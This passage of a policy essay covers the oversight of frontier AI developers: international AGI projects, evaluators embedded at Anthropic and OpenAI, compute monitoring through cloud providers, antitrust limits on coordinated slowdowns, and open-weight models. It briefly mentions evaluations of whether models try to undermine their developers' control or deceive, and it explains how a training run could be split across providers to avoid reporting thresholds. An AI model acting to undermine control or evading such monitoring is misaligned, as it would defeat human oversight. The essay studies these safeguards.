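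Another reply is that centralization might slow progress, which could be a benefit. The Manhattan Project sped up the atomic bomb, but hardly anyone in the West had been working on one before it began. Fusion energy may be a closer parallel, because governments concentrated their money on one kind of reactor and progress was slow, though fusion may just be hard. Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion is stronger, however, when we consider that a president would choose the director of a centralized AI project, and if that director were careless, there would be no rival project run more carefully.

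Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* makes the opposite case and argues for a coalition of mostly democratic countries with at least a short monopoly, which would let the project slow down for a few months at the most dangerous stage. Members would ban other very large training runs, hire one or more companies to build the AI, and divide the encrypted weights among the founding countries. Every founding member would be able to shut down the data centres. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone but not to decide when to release a model. These vetoes partly address the worry about one country's leaders, but the United States would have to accept that foreign governments could shut down data centres on its soil. The proposal's author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely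 to solve the problem of controlling AI.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

With only a handful of frontier developers, an outside body can realistically put people inside each one. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains why this is useful. Outsiders have usually tested the finished model shortly before release. Such a test doesn't cover the company's own monitoring, on which the risk partly depends, and it could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

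Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but the company can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

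The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later and assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers move faster. METR could say where it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers can't check much of its reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation.

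Competition partly explains this secrecy. A single developer would have no domestic rivals to protect its methods from, but if it were a government project, it would probably classify those methods.

OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began these assessments in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations' tasks and terms differ, as described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

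| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |
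| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

This falls short of what an employee can see. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

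These limits would have mattered before the Hugging Face attack, when one OpenAI team's warning never reached the people who restarted the tests. An outsider who could read both teams' messages might have connected the warning to the restarted tests, but one who could speak only to approved staff might have needed luck to do so.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz notes that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That protection is useful because readers would learn something from repeated refusals.

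Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Evaluators can also have a financial conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

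Anthropic's Dario Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Even with legal powers, those supervisors miss things. In 2012 about 110 American examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase, but none sat in the office whose traders lost more than $6 billion that year. Six evaluators without legal powers can't replace a regulator, but they can find problems that a company would have missed or kept quiet, and a company that threw them out would have to explain why. METR now works inside both companies, so it might notice that one takes a precaution the other lacks, if its confidentiality agreements let it use what it has learned.

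### Cloud providers

A regulator could monitor many developers at once through a small number of cloud providers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that the largest data centres send auditors regular, anonymized reports of how customers use the centres' chips. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips to learn whether they were in use, without seeing customers' data. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The government could order the provider to stop any undeclared run.

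Providers would all have to report to the same office, because a developer could split a training run among several of them. If six providers each handled an equal share of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, each would see only about 8 × 10²⁵, which is below a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Splitting a run this way is slow and awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but a developer that wanted to avoid inspection might accept the delay.

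Google and xAI have their own data centres and could avoid a reporting rule that covered only rented machines, so the rule would have to cover everyone who runs a large site.

Making a provider the gatekeeper also creates a conflict of interest. Google rents computing power to Anthropic and competes with it, so it might be too quick to cut Anthropic off, while a provider that depended on one customer for its income might be too slow to act. Amazon's report on Fable 5 shows that a provider will sometimes raise concerns about a company it has invested in. It would be safer to let providers detect and report suspicious runs and have a public body decide whether to stop them, except in an emergency.

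### Slowing down together

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In the text Gyges quotes, Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

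An agreement to hold back is easier to keep in a small group. Suppose *n* identical companies share a yearly profit equally while all of them hold back. A company that breaks the agreement takes the whole profit for one year, but then the others retaliate and nobody earns anything after that. If a dollar next year is worth δ dollars today, holding back is worth 1/[*n*(1 − δ)] times the yearly profit to each company, and breaking the agreement is worth one year's profit. A company therefore gains by breaking the agreement unless δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two companies, 0.8 for five and 0.95 for twenty. This assumes that the others can retaliate. If a year's lead were enough to win the race for good, the threat of retaliation would not deter either of two companies.

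Economists use the same calculation to explain price cartels, and American courts are suspicious of rivals that agree to hold back. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's defence that competitive bidding among engineers would lead to unsafe buildings. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to postpone their next models, a court might also reject a defence based on safety.

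Safety is also a reason for the suspicion, because companies have colluded to delay precautions. In 1969 the US government accused carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A regulator that let AI developers agree on a pace would have to make sure they weren't also agreeing to do less testing.

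Large developers have several lawful ways to coordinate. Each company can slow down on its own, and they can lobby together for a law that binds them all. Sharing information about accidents is usually less risky legally than agreeing on release dates. The Defense Production Act also lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies, and it gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Similarly, Europe's steel quotas worked because a public authority set and enforced them.

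In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He has a point about the paperwork, because assessments and audits have large fixed costs that a company of Anthropic's size can pay far more easily than a start-up can. Large companies could also help write standards that suited their own methods. But the waiting period would mainly affect the developers with the strongest models and give everyone else time to catch up, which would be an odd request from a leading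 company that only wanted to keep competitors out. A law that exempted small developers until their models reached a dangerous level of capability would address much of the objection. If the government set and published that level, the leading companies would have less chance to influence it.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

If the leading developers paused for 90 days while everyone else continued at the same speed, their lead over the best open-weight models would shrink from about four months to about one. But the followers would probably slow down somewhat, because they learn so much from the leaders. Whether a pause among a few companies would delay dangerous capabilities or only change who reached them first depends largely on how much the followers would slow, which is uncertain.

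When only a few companies have the most capable models, defenders have more time to prepare for misuse. If a model can find serious software flaws, those companies can limit access to it and help others repair the flaws, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The lag behind the leading models on cyber tests is four to seven months, which may be long enough to fix the most important systems. That is probably too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen, so a model that helped people make such a pathogen would be far more dangerous once anyone could download it.

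Open weights matter less for accidents inside a leading developer. Closer oversight of OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack regardless of what anyone else had published. When the danger comes from the newest and largest models, regulators still benefit from having few developers to watch, though the same accident may become possible elsewhere within a year.

Open weights can also undo some of the harm of concentration. They give users an alternative if a dominant developer raises its prices or biases its answers, and they let independent researchers study a model without permission. Hadshar and Davidson propose a more limited way to spread power: making the leader sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Selling weights to a few vetted projects would be less dangerous than publishing them, but the weights could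 then leak from any buyer as well as from the leader.

The best open-weight models come from a few companies, most of them Chinese. An agreement not to publish the most dangerous models would therefore need the consent of relatively few developers, but it would also need the cooperation of both the Chinese and US governments.
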